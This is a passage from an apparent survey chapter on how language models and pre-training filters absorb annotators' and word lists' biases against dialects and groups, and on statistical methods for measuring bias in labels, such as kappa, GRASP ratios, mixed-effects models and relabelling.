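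Hofmann and colleagues infer that the models took these stereotypes from their training text, but did not test this by changing the text. The inference is strong for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which were trained on text alone, without annotators' ratings or preferences. To check whether the models were simply biased against unusual writing, the researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither accounted for the results. Each of eight features of AAE, such as "finna" for something about to happen, was enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

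It is less clear which documents models learned the association from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined the dialect's presence in 12 open corpora. They judged that more than a quarter of the texts containing it in C4, a widely used collection drawn from Common Crawl, may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. If the dialect often appeared in such texts during training, a model would learn to connect it with those stereotypes. Confirming this would require an experiment like the pronoun swaps, in which researchers put the dialect into other kinds of text.

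Human feedback did not remove the prejudice. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the study trained on people's preferences, the top adjectives were all positive for African Americans and all negative for writers of AAE. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that such training widened the gap by improving what models write about race while leaving their associations with the dialect unchanged. This is likely because annotators can easily spot and reject an insulting reply about Black people, but would rarely see a pair of replies that revealed what a model infers about a person from their grammar. OLMo's results for carpenters fit the same pattern, since later training changed the overall number of women much more than which jobs they held.

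Later studies have found the prejudice in other models. Kondapally and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all from 2024, rated AAE more harshly in paired tweets. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), three models suggested jobs for the writers of 15 pairs of sentences. They suggested musician and construction worker more often for writers of AAE, and teacher, counsellor and journalist more often for writers of standard English. Fifteen pairs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the jobs are similar to those in the 2024 study.

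## Content filters and the human judgements inside them

Every filter that deletes offensive text from a pre-training corpus follows a list that someone wrote, labels that annotators supplied or examples that a developer chose. Filtering can therefore reproduce these people's prejudices even though nobody labels the corpus page by page, and it applies their judgements to far more text than anyone could read.

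### How each kind of filter works

The simplest filter is a word list. The builders of C4 deleted every page that contained an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces this list to a search engine whose staff wanted to keep such words out of autocomplete suggestions. If the list includes "bitch", the filter removes the birthday post described earlier and everything else on its page.

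Because one match is enough to delete a page, longer pages are more likely to be deleted. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and matches occur at random, a 500-word page has a 5% chance of deletion and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. In C4, the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text.

Other filters block whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for each web address, based on words that the developers chose and weighted by severity. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list that schools use to control internet access, which one person, Fabrice Prigent, updates two or three times a week. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extends the same list with sites where forbidden expressions are common. Its developers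 set the thresholds by hand and accepted blocking many harmless sites to catch more harmful ones.

A toxicity classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes whatever scores above a chosen cut-off. In a simple classifier,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where x₁, x₂ and so on count particular words, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled comments. If annotators often called comments with a certain word toxic, that word gets a positive weight. Suppose b is −3, "bitch" has a weight of 3.5 and "birthday" has a weight of −0.5. The birthday post then scores 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.3 removes it and a cut-off of 0.7 keeps it. Perspective API's documentation suggests anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals.

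Larger classifiers use context, but not always well. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test in which four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Some developers refer doubtful cases to a language model. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing data for later training stages, can accept texts that score below 0.1, reject those above 0.5 and have a language model judge the rest.

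Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish texts in collections they consider good from random web pages. Each text is labelled by its source, so nobody has to rate individual pages, and the human judgement is in the choice of collections.

### How label bias becomes selection bias

In the earlier example, groups A and B each wrote 1,000 posts, including 100 offensive ones. Annotators flagged all the offensive posts, plus 180 of B's harmless ones. Suppose a filter learns to reproduce these labels and deletes every flagged post. It keeps 900 of A's posts and 720 of B's, so B's share of the corpus falls from 50% to 44%.

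The label bias in the classifier's training data has become selection bias in the corpus. If the filter keeps a share k_A of A's posts and k_B of B's, then

(B's posts / A's posts) after filtering = (k_B / k_A) · (B's posts / A's posts) before filtering.

Here the ratio k_B / k_A is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.8. If a second filter has the same ratio and its errors are independent of the first's, applying both filters multiplies the ratio of B's posts to A's by 0.64.

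The filter also changes how the corpus represents group B, because it tends to delete posts whose words annotators misread. The text left for training a language model may contain few friendly uses of a reclaimed word. Relabelling the filtered corpus can't restore the deleted posts. The developer has to correct the labels used to train the classifier, retrain it, and run it again on the original collection.

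### Earlier evidence from C4 and GPT-3

A word list can cause the same selection bias without any labels. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list, using the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. AAE documents were therefore kept at about 0.62 times the rate of white-aligned documents (k_B / k_A ≈ 0.62).

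AAE made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. The removal rate implies a share of about 0.11% before the word list was applied, so most of AAE's scarcity had other causes. The dialect model was also built for tweets and may be less accurate on web pages.

Only about 31% of the excluded documents belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more closely associated with removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed ordinary discussions of same-sex relationships.

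Quality filters favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, an influential 2020 model, from its published description. The filter gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and compared each newspaper's average score with facts about its school and area.

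Scores were higher for larger schools and for wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest (doubling local home values added about one percentage point), but the combined difference can be larger. By the study's estimates, a paper from an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 12 points higher on average than one from an entirely rural county, in an area where the figures are 20% and $100,000.

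These characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The filter was also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. It gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores, and rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction.

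### Who is mentioned in deleted text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined whom the deleted sentences are about, while the studies of C4 and GPT-3 were mostly about whose writing a filter removes. They ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and grouped those people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

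| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
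| Quality filter based on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier correctly conclude that such filters make women's underrepresentation worse, but the change is small. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by calculation from these figures, 21.2% after the Shutterstock list was applied. The WebText-based quality filter raised their share to 24.7%.

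Quality filters don't replace toxicity filters. One based on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

What counts as harmful also depends on the filter. The Shutterstock list most often matched "dick", which is also a man's name, "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The researchers used a version of the Hatebase list that Davidson and others had refined with their labelled tweets, and its most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

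### The June 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* extends this work to transgender people and to *guardrails*, models that screen a chatbot's prompts and replies while people use it. It covers four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also covers three guardrails: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and the academic model MD-Judge.

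The researchers started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. They compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups in 72,659 sentences, which they described as those that at least one filter had flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
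| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The paper's own figures contradict its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Of the four filters, only the Shutterstock list flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people. The other three didn't flag Central Americans too often either. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged sentences about them unusually rarely, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The three guardrails did flag both groups too often.

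The percentages are also hard to interpret because they are shares of the flagged sentences about each group, not of all the text about it. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 200 of every 10,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 212 about cisgender people but only 60 about transgender people. The list then accounts for 49% of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and 77% of those about transgender people, although it flags both groups at the same rate. The guardrails tended to agree with the Shutterstock list, so counting only flagged sentences could affect their figures too. For women, the earlier study of unselected text supports the result, but the audit has no equivalent check for transgender people.

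The four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%. They should add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, so the selection and the table probably used different thresholds. The margins of error for each group also treat sentences as independent, even though several can come from the same page. A few repetitive websites could therefore strongly influence a result like the 99.3% for Central Americans.

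Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They could also describe the harm of keeping each sentence and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. Common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information (76 sentences) or expressed a political viewpoint (54). One such sentence, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, described how doctors examine warts.

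These results show that the filters delete text that some readers would keep, but the 88.5% figure does not apply to filtered text in general. The researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and asking about the harm of removal may have made the students more lenient. The two students agreed 85% of the time, or 0.46 on a chance-corrected measure. Their judgements are also labels, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* acknowledges that two people can't represent how different cultures and groups judge harm.

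The filters also missed harmful text. MD-Judge classified 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed as containing toxic or demeaning content, although some of these classifications may be wrong.

### The argument for filtering

The case for filtering a corpus rests on four premises:

1. A model learns to produce the kinds of text it was trained on, including abuse.
2. A filter can remove most of the abuse without deleting much else.
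3. The model doesn't need the deleted text.
4. Correcting the model afterwards is less reliable than never training it on abuse.

There is good evidence that filtering toxic text out of training data makes models less toxic and less biased. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API, and the models trained on the most heavily filtered versions generated the least toxic text. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing every toxic sentence significantly reduced bias in their small models. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance by the same slight amount but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxic text, not just from shrinking the corpus.

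The audits are evidence against the second premise. Whether the third holds depends on how much text the developer deletes. Longpre and colleagues tested their models on questions from seven areas, most of them unrelated to toxicity.

| Perspective cut-off | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
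| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

The researchers suggest that the losses may come from having less training text, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because deleting the *least* toxic 8% raised the score by 1.7 points. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored highly for both toxicity and quality. Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, which matters to developers who want to build moderation tools. Deleting only the highest-scoring 2% of the text did not measurably reduce question-answering performance.

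The fourth premise is stronger for dangerous knowledge than for abuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that a model trained without certain texts about biological threats still lacked knowledge of those threats even when people tampered with it. Filtering for toxicity doesn't seem to protect as lastingly. The paper suggests this is because a model can produce abuse without precise knowledge.

### The argument against filtering

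Opponents of filtering reason as follows:

1. Filters delete harmless text by and about some groups more often than others.
2. A model trained on the remaining text serves those groups less well.
3. A model that has seen abuse is easier to steer away from it.
4. Developers should therefore keep the text and correct the model later.

The evidence from C4 supports the first premise for dialects. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested the second directly by training models on filtered text and measuring their average prediction penalty. A model trained without this filtering predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with penalties of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups compared, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and filtering worsened predictions of it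 the most.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for the third premise in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several corrections, including *steering*, which finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the model away from the toxic side.

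Steering causes side effects if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something else. The researchers measure this overlap for a feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length one. If the overlap is 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also shifts the other feature by 8 units. In a toy model, the overlap fell as a rare feature became more common in the training data. By analogy, a model that has seen more abuse should represent toxicity more separately, which would make it easier to correct.

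The table shows how toxic the models' replies were on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts from a test called ToxiGen.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic but every corrected model less toxic. Strong steering did more harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text when the training data included 4chan. The benefit of weak steering also began to shrink when more than about 10% of the text came from 4chan. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best proportion by experiment. Their models were small, and a forum full of abuse is a poor substitute for the mixture of abuse, slang and medical advice that real filters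 delete.

Correcting the model later also relies on annotators' judgements. Li and colleagues used human labels to find the direction for toxicity and scored the results with Perspective API, which was trained on people's ratings. A model steered by those labels could learn to avoid a dialect as well as abuse.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had already found such an effect. They applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 after its pre-training, using comments that crowd workers had labelled. One method doubled the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and raised it by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on AAE to perplexity on white-aligned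 English from about 3 to almost 400. Crowd workers also found that the corrected models were more likely to change the subject after a prompt in AAE.

Xu and colleagues blame both annotators who misread the dialect and a sample in which identity words often appeared in abuse. The methods are old, but both proposed causes would also affect newer methods that use similar labels.

Neither argument therefore removes the need for annotation. Developers have more reason to filter if they release a model without later training, and more reason to keep abusive text if they are building a moderation tool. In either case, they need better evidence about the labels behind a strict filter than about those behind one that removes only the most extreme 2%.

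### What developers of open corpora do now

Some researchers rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this made models much less toxic with almost no loss on other tasks. Trhlik and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus, but bias fell only a little. They suspect that the rewriting added Llama's style and biases to the corpus.

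Many developers still don't explain their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on models and datasets, and found that the reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention filtering for harmful content. Dolma's developers did report testing their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name the annotated datasets behind Apertus's filter. The Chinese datasets include a set of comments labelled only for toxicity about sexuality, so what the filter treats as toxic may be somewhat different in Chinese.

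Developers can also choose sources that seem less likely to contain abuse. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes an open collection with 36 billion tokens of new Dutch material. The collection leaves out Reddit and most of Common Crawl, partly to reduce offensive content, and relies mainly on curated and openly licensed text. This reduces the need for a toxicity classifier, but it also favours writers who publish under an open licence. Some of the text comes from Dutch archives and is at least 100 years old, so it may contain stereotypes that were acceptable at the time.

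## Measuring bias in a set of labels

Filters, reward models and toxicity classifiers can learn prejudices from their labels, so developers have good reason to check the labels before training on them. A common check is to measure how often annotators agree. This is easy because it requires only the labels, but it is poorly suited to finding prejudices that annotators share.

### Agreement between annotators

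Two people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

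Two students judged 500 sentences for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* and agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.46. These two figures imply a chance agreement of (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 72%, which is high because both students wanted to keep most sentences. If they wanted to remove equal numbers, each would have removed about 83. They would have agreed to keep 379 sentences and remove 46, and disagreed on the other 75. So they would have agreed on only 38% of the 121 sentences that at least one of them wanted to remove.

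Kappa becomes unreliable when nearly all the labels are the same, so a low kappa can mean that one label is rare rather than that the annotators were careless. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a large collection of online comments about social groups. Raters who checked samples for irrelevant material agreed on 95.3% to 99.0% of the comments, depending on the topic, but kappa ranged from 0.556 to 0.852. For age, only one or two of the sampled comments were irrelevant, and the paper calls kappa uninformative there. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on summarising court rulings, reports a more extreme case, in which two sets of scores for the form of the summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time but kappa was −0.11.

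Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different people gave the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains that alpha works for several types of data and with missing labels. On a five-point scale, alpha can treat a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 4 and a 5.

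Alpha pools everyone's labels to calculate the agreement expected by chance, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own rates. Suppose one annotator flags 10 of 100 posts and another flags those 10 plus 20 others. Kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38, because alpha doesn't account for one annotator being stricter.

Neither coefficient compares the labels with the intended ones. In the 1,000-post example, group B wrote 100 offensive posts and 900 harmless ones, and annotators flagged 180 of the harmless ones as offensive. The table shows kappa for two annotators who both recognise all the offensive posts but label the harmless ones in different ways.

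| Two annotators labelling group B's posts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Both label every post correctly | 1.00 |
| Both wrongly flag the same 180 posts | 1.00 |
| One labels correctly, the other wrongly flags 180 | 0.44 |
| Each wrongly flags 180 posts at random | 0.29 |

Two annotators with the same prejudice score as well on measures of agreement, such as kappa, as two who make no mistakes. If most of a pool shares the prejudice, an accurate annotator will agree least with the others. A project that dismisses annotators for disagreeing too often would then lose its most accurate annotator, and its kappa would rise.

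### Comparing groups of annotators

A prejudice that only some annotators hold may show up as a difference between groups. Cui and colleagues measure this as the gap between a group's average label and the average over the whole dataset. This measure is flawed when groups differ in size. Suppose men supply 80% of the labels and flag 30% of posts, while women supply 20% and flag 50%. The overall average is 34%, so the gap is 4 points for men and 16 for women. Women look like the outliers only because they supplied fewer labels. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem if both labelled the same posts.

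Two groups can also have the same average rating while disagreeing about which posts are offensive. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how much a group's members agree with each other and with everyone else. It uses alpha for agreement within the group and a similar coefficient for pairs of one member and one outsider. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio above 1 if members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

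They applied this to 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The same 104 Americans had rated every conversation for safety.

| Raters | Number | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| All white raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
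| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The figure for all white raters doesn't show the difference between the men and the women. White women agreed more with other people than with each other, so knowing that a rater was a white woman does little to help predict how she would label a conversation.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether such ratios could arise by chance by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculating the ratios. The shuffling kept each person's 350 ratings together, so the test didn't treat them as independent evidence. Of the five ratios in the table, only the ratio for white men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

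A high ratio doesn't indicate who is right. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with two to one for raters overall. They may have overlooked harm, or other raters may have been too cautious. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by, for example, poor rater training.

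### Separating strict annotators from biased ones

An annotator who flags a lot of posts in a dialect may simply flag a lot of posts. A mixed-effects model separates the two possibilities by estimating several influences on each rating at once:

rating_ij = μ + a_i + t_j + βg_i + γd_j + δ(g_i × d_j) + e_ij.

Here μ is the baseline, a_i is annotator i's general strictness, and t_j is how offensive post j seems to everyone. The variable g_i is 1 if the annotator speaks the dialect and 0 otherwise, d_j is 1 if the post is written in it and 0 otherwise, and e_ij is the remaining error. The coefficients β and γ measure the overall effects of the annotator's group and the post's dialect. The interaction coefficient δ measures how differently the two groups respond to the dialect.

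*Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) calls the annotator's term a random intercept because it shifts all of that person's ratings and the model assumes these shifts follow a common distribution. A random slope lets each annotator respond differently to a feature such as dialect.

Suppose two groups of annotators flag the following shares of the same posts.

| Annotators | Standard English | Dialect | Difference |
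|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't speak the dialect | 12% | 28% | 16 points |
| People who speak it | 14% | 16% | 2 points |

The interaction is 14 points. General strictness can't explain it, since the dialect's speakers are slightly stricter about standard English. If they had flagged 14% of the standard English posts and 30% of the dialect posts, the interaction would be zero. Both groups would then flag the dialect posts 16 points more often than the standard English ones, either because the dialect posts were more offensive or because both groups shared a prejudice against the dialect. The model can't distinguish between these explanations.

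Interactions can also arise by accident. *Who and What?* considered up to 5,264 possible effects in its analyses of offensive and hateful language. In one dataset, Hindu annotators appeared to rate posts with a lot of slang and misspellings as less hateful. More Hindu annotators happened to receive such posts, and the researchers attributed the effect to how the data were sampled. In another dataset, they split the annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half's ratings of the same posts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both.

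*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) used a mixed-effects model to test whether gender and three attitude scales predicted who would label a text sexist. Gender was no longer a significant predictor after correction for multiple tests. The only effect that remained significant was for people with a high score on one of the scales. If the model used the standard method for yes-or-no labels, their odds of labelling a text sexist were about 14 times as high (95% range 2 to 89). People with very high scores on the same scale showed no significant effect.

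Small groups are the main weakness of all these comparisons. The ratio for white men in the chatbot study is based on nine people. Only two of its raters were white Millennials, so agreement within that group would be measured from a single pair. In a second dataset of social media comments, the 41 people who gave their gender as neither man nor woman had a ratio of 2.17. They were 1% of the 4,309 raters, and a typical comment had about 24 ratings, so few comments can have been rated by more than one of them.

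Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't make up for having too few people in each group. If annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, a study would need about 67 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 points, the size Pei and Jurgens reported, however many posts each person rated. In one test by Mehrotra and colleagues, random sampling produced an average of only nine labels from people over 50.

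### Relabelling by a second pool

A more direct test is to have other people relabel some of the posts without seeing the original labels. In the 1,000-post example, annotators labelled 280 of group B's posts offensive under label bias. A second pool that labelled every post correctly would overturn 180 of these labels, or 64%. Under selection bias, all 100 offensive labels in the collection are correct, so the second pool would overturn none.

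The test doesn't need a perfect second pool, but it does need one without the same prejudice.

| Second pool | Labels overturned under label bias | Labels overturned under selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 64% | 0% |
| Makes random mistakes on one post in ten | 61% | 10% |
| Wrongly flags half of the same 180 posts | 32% | 0% |
| Wrongly flags all of the same 180 posts | 0% | 0% |

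A high rate of overturned labels is therefore better evidence than a low one. Relabelling can also be quick. If the labels are biased and the second pool is accurate, it should overturn about 32 labels in a random sample of 50 of group B's flagged posts. The second pool should also relabel some of group A's posts, because a generally lenient pool would overturn labels for both groups. It should relabel some unflagged posts too, because the original annotators may have missed abuse.

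*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) applies this approach to toxicity ratings by comparing pools of raters with particular identities to a control pool. Each pool scores the same comments on a four-point scale. For comments that mention an identity, the paper counts equal average scores as high agreement and a difference of a point or more as low agreement. But pools can disagree even when their averages are equal. If everyone in one pool gives a comment 2, and the other pool is split evenly between 1 and 3, both averages are 2.

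Experts can also serve as the second pool. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) examines interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The researchers compared these codes with labels from three language models and found that the models' errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics. The models are now old, but the same comparison works for any annotator, human or machine. How errors are distributed across groups matters more for bias than the total number of errors, because errors spread evenly across groups would not distort a comparison between them.

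Whether the second pool of annotators deserves more trust than the first depends on what the labels are for. Adding a third pool would not settle the question, because its labels could be doubted too. If the labels are meant to apply a written policy, the people who wrote the policy can say what it means. Ashwin and colleagues had a similar reason to rely on the sociologists, who belonged to the team behind the coding scheme. If the labels are meant to record what a population thinks, the better pool is the one that represents that population.

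Members of the writer's community are a natural choice for judging what the writer meant, though they may disagree, as they did about reclaimed slurs. Agreement among several independent pools of annotators is more convincing than one pool's verdict, but all the pools could share a prejudice. A project eventually has to choose a standard and defend that choice.

### Paired texts and added context

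An experimenter can avoid some of this dispute by changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest the same. For example, some annotators might rate "I'm finna head home" while others rate "I'm about to head home". The experimenter subtracts the share who flag the standard version from the share who flag the dialect version, then averages the result over many pairs. The choice of texts can't explain a difference, because every text appears in both versions.

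Each annotator should see only one of the two versions, since anyone who sees both may guess the experiment's purpose and answer consistently. This makes the experiment fairly expensive. If annotators would flag one version 25% of the time and the other 35%, an experimenter needs about 325 independent labels of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The method assumes that the change shouldn't affect the label. This is reasonable for "finna", but less so for "I saw his ass yesterday" if the project's policy bans all swearing. Swapping group names raises a similar problem. A policy that protects every age group should treat "I hate boomers" and "I hate millennials" alike, but replacing "boomers" with a persecuted minority could change the correct label if the policy takes persecution into account.

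Another kind of experiment keeps the text the same and randomly varies what annotators know about it. In the 2019 experiment on African American English (AAE), telling workers a tweet's likely dialect lowered their ratings, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the workers had understood the tweets better or just become more lenient. Adding clearly abusive posts would help separate these explanations, as the following invented figures show.

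| Dialect posts | Flagged without context | With context, if understanding improves | With context, if annotators become lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Abusive | 90% | 90% | 75% |

Someone still has to decide which posts are abusive, but the experimenter can choose clear cases and avoid the posts that people argue about.

Both kinds of experiment show that a feature or a piece of information causes annotators to change their labels. They don't measure the bias in an existing dataset unless they use posts from that dataset and the same kind of annotators. An effect on carefully chosen pairs could be large even if the phrases being tested are rare in the dataset.

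### Circular error rates

Developers often look for bias by comparing a classifier's error rates between groups. One popular standard, *equalised odds*, requires a classifier to catch the same share of truly offensive posts in every group and to wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones. Cui and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on labels biased against AAE will violate this standard. But developers won't see the violation if their test labels have the same bias. In the 1,000-post example, a classifier that copies the annotators has a measured false-alarm rate of zero for both groups, although it flags 20% of group B's harmless posts.

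Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied label bias in tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers train and test these tools on arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes. If police are less likely to arrest white offenders, a larger share of white reoffenders are wrongly labelled as not having reoffended. A tool that looks fair as a predictor of arrest could then be unfair as a predictor of crime.

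Their solution is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the results would change if a given share of the labels were wrong. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that journalists had accused of bias against Black defendants. COMPAS wrongly rated 23% of white defendants with no new arrest as high-risk and 48% of those with a new arrest as low-risk. The researchers then assumed that white and Black defendants reoffended at the same rate, which would mean that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than in the recorded data.

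The same reasoning applies to posts that annotators wrongly flag. Suppose a classifier flags 250 of group B's 280 posts labelled offensive and 50 of the 720 labelled harmless. Its measured false-alarm rate is 50 / 720, or 7%. If w of the offensive labels are wrong and the classifier flags k of those w posts, its true false-alarm rate is

(50 + k) / (720 + w).

The tester doesn't know k, but k can't exceed w, and at most 30 of the wrongly labelled posts can be among those the classifier left alone. These limits give a range for each value of w.

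| Posts wrongly labelled offensive | True false-alarm rate for group B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 50 | 9–13% |
| 100 | 15–18% |
| 180 | 22–26% |

If group A's labels are correct and its false-alarm rate is also 7%, the classifier looks fair on the recorded labels. Fifty wrong labels among group B's 1,000 posts would be enough to make that conclusion false. The table doesn't show how many labels are wrong, but relabelling a small sample could provide an estimate.

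*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that classifier thresholds chosen to equalise the measured rates on biased data generally leave those rates unequal on the true labels. Tests of reward models have the same weakness when developers measure how often a model predicts the choices of the raters who supplied its training data.

### A proposed audit of raters' state

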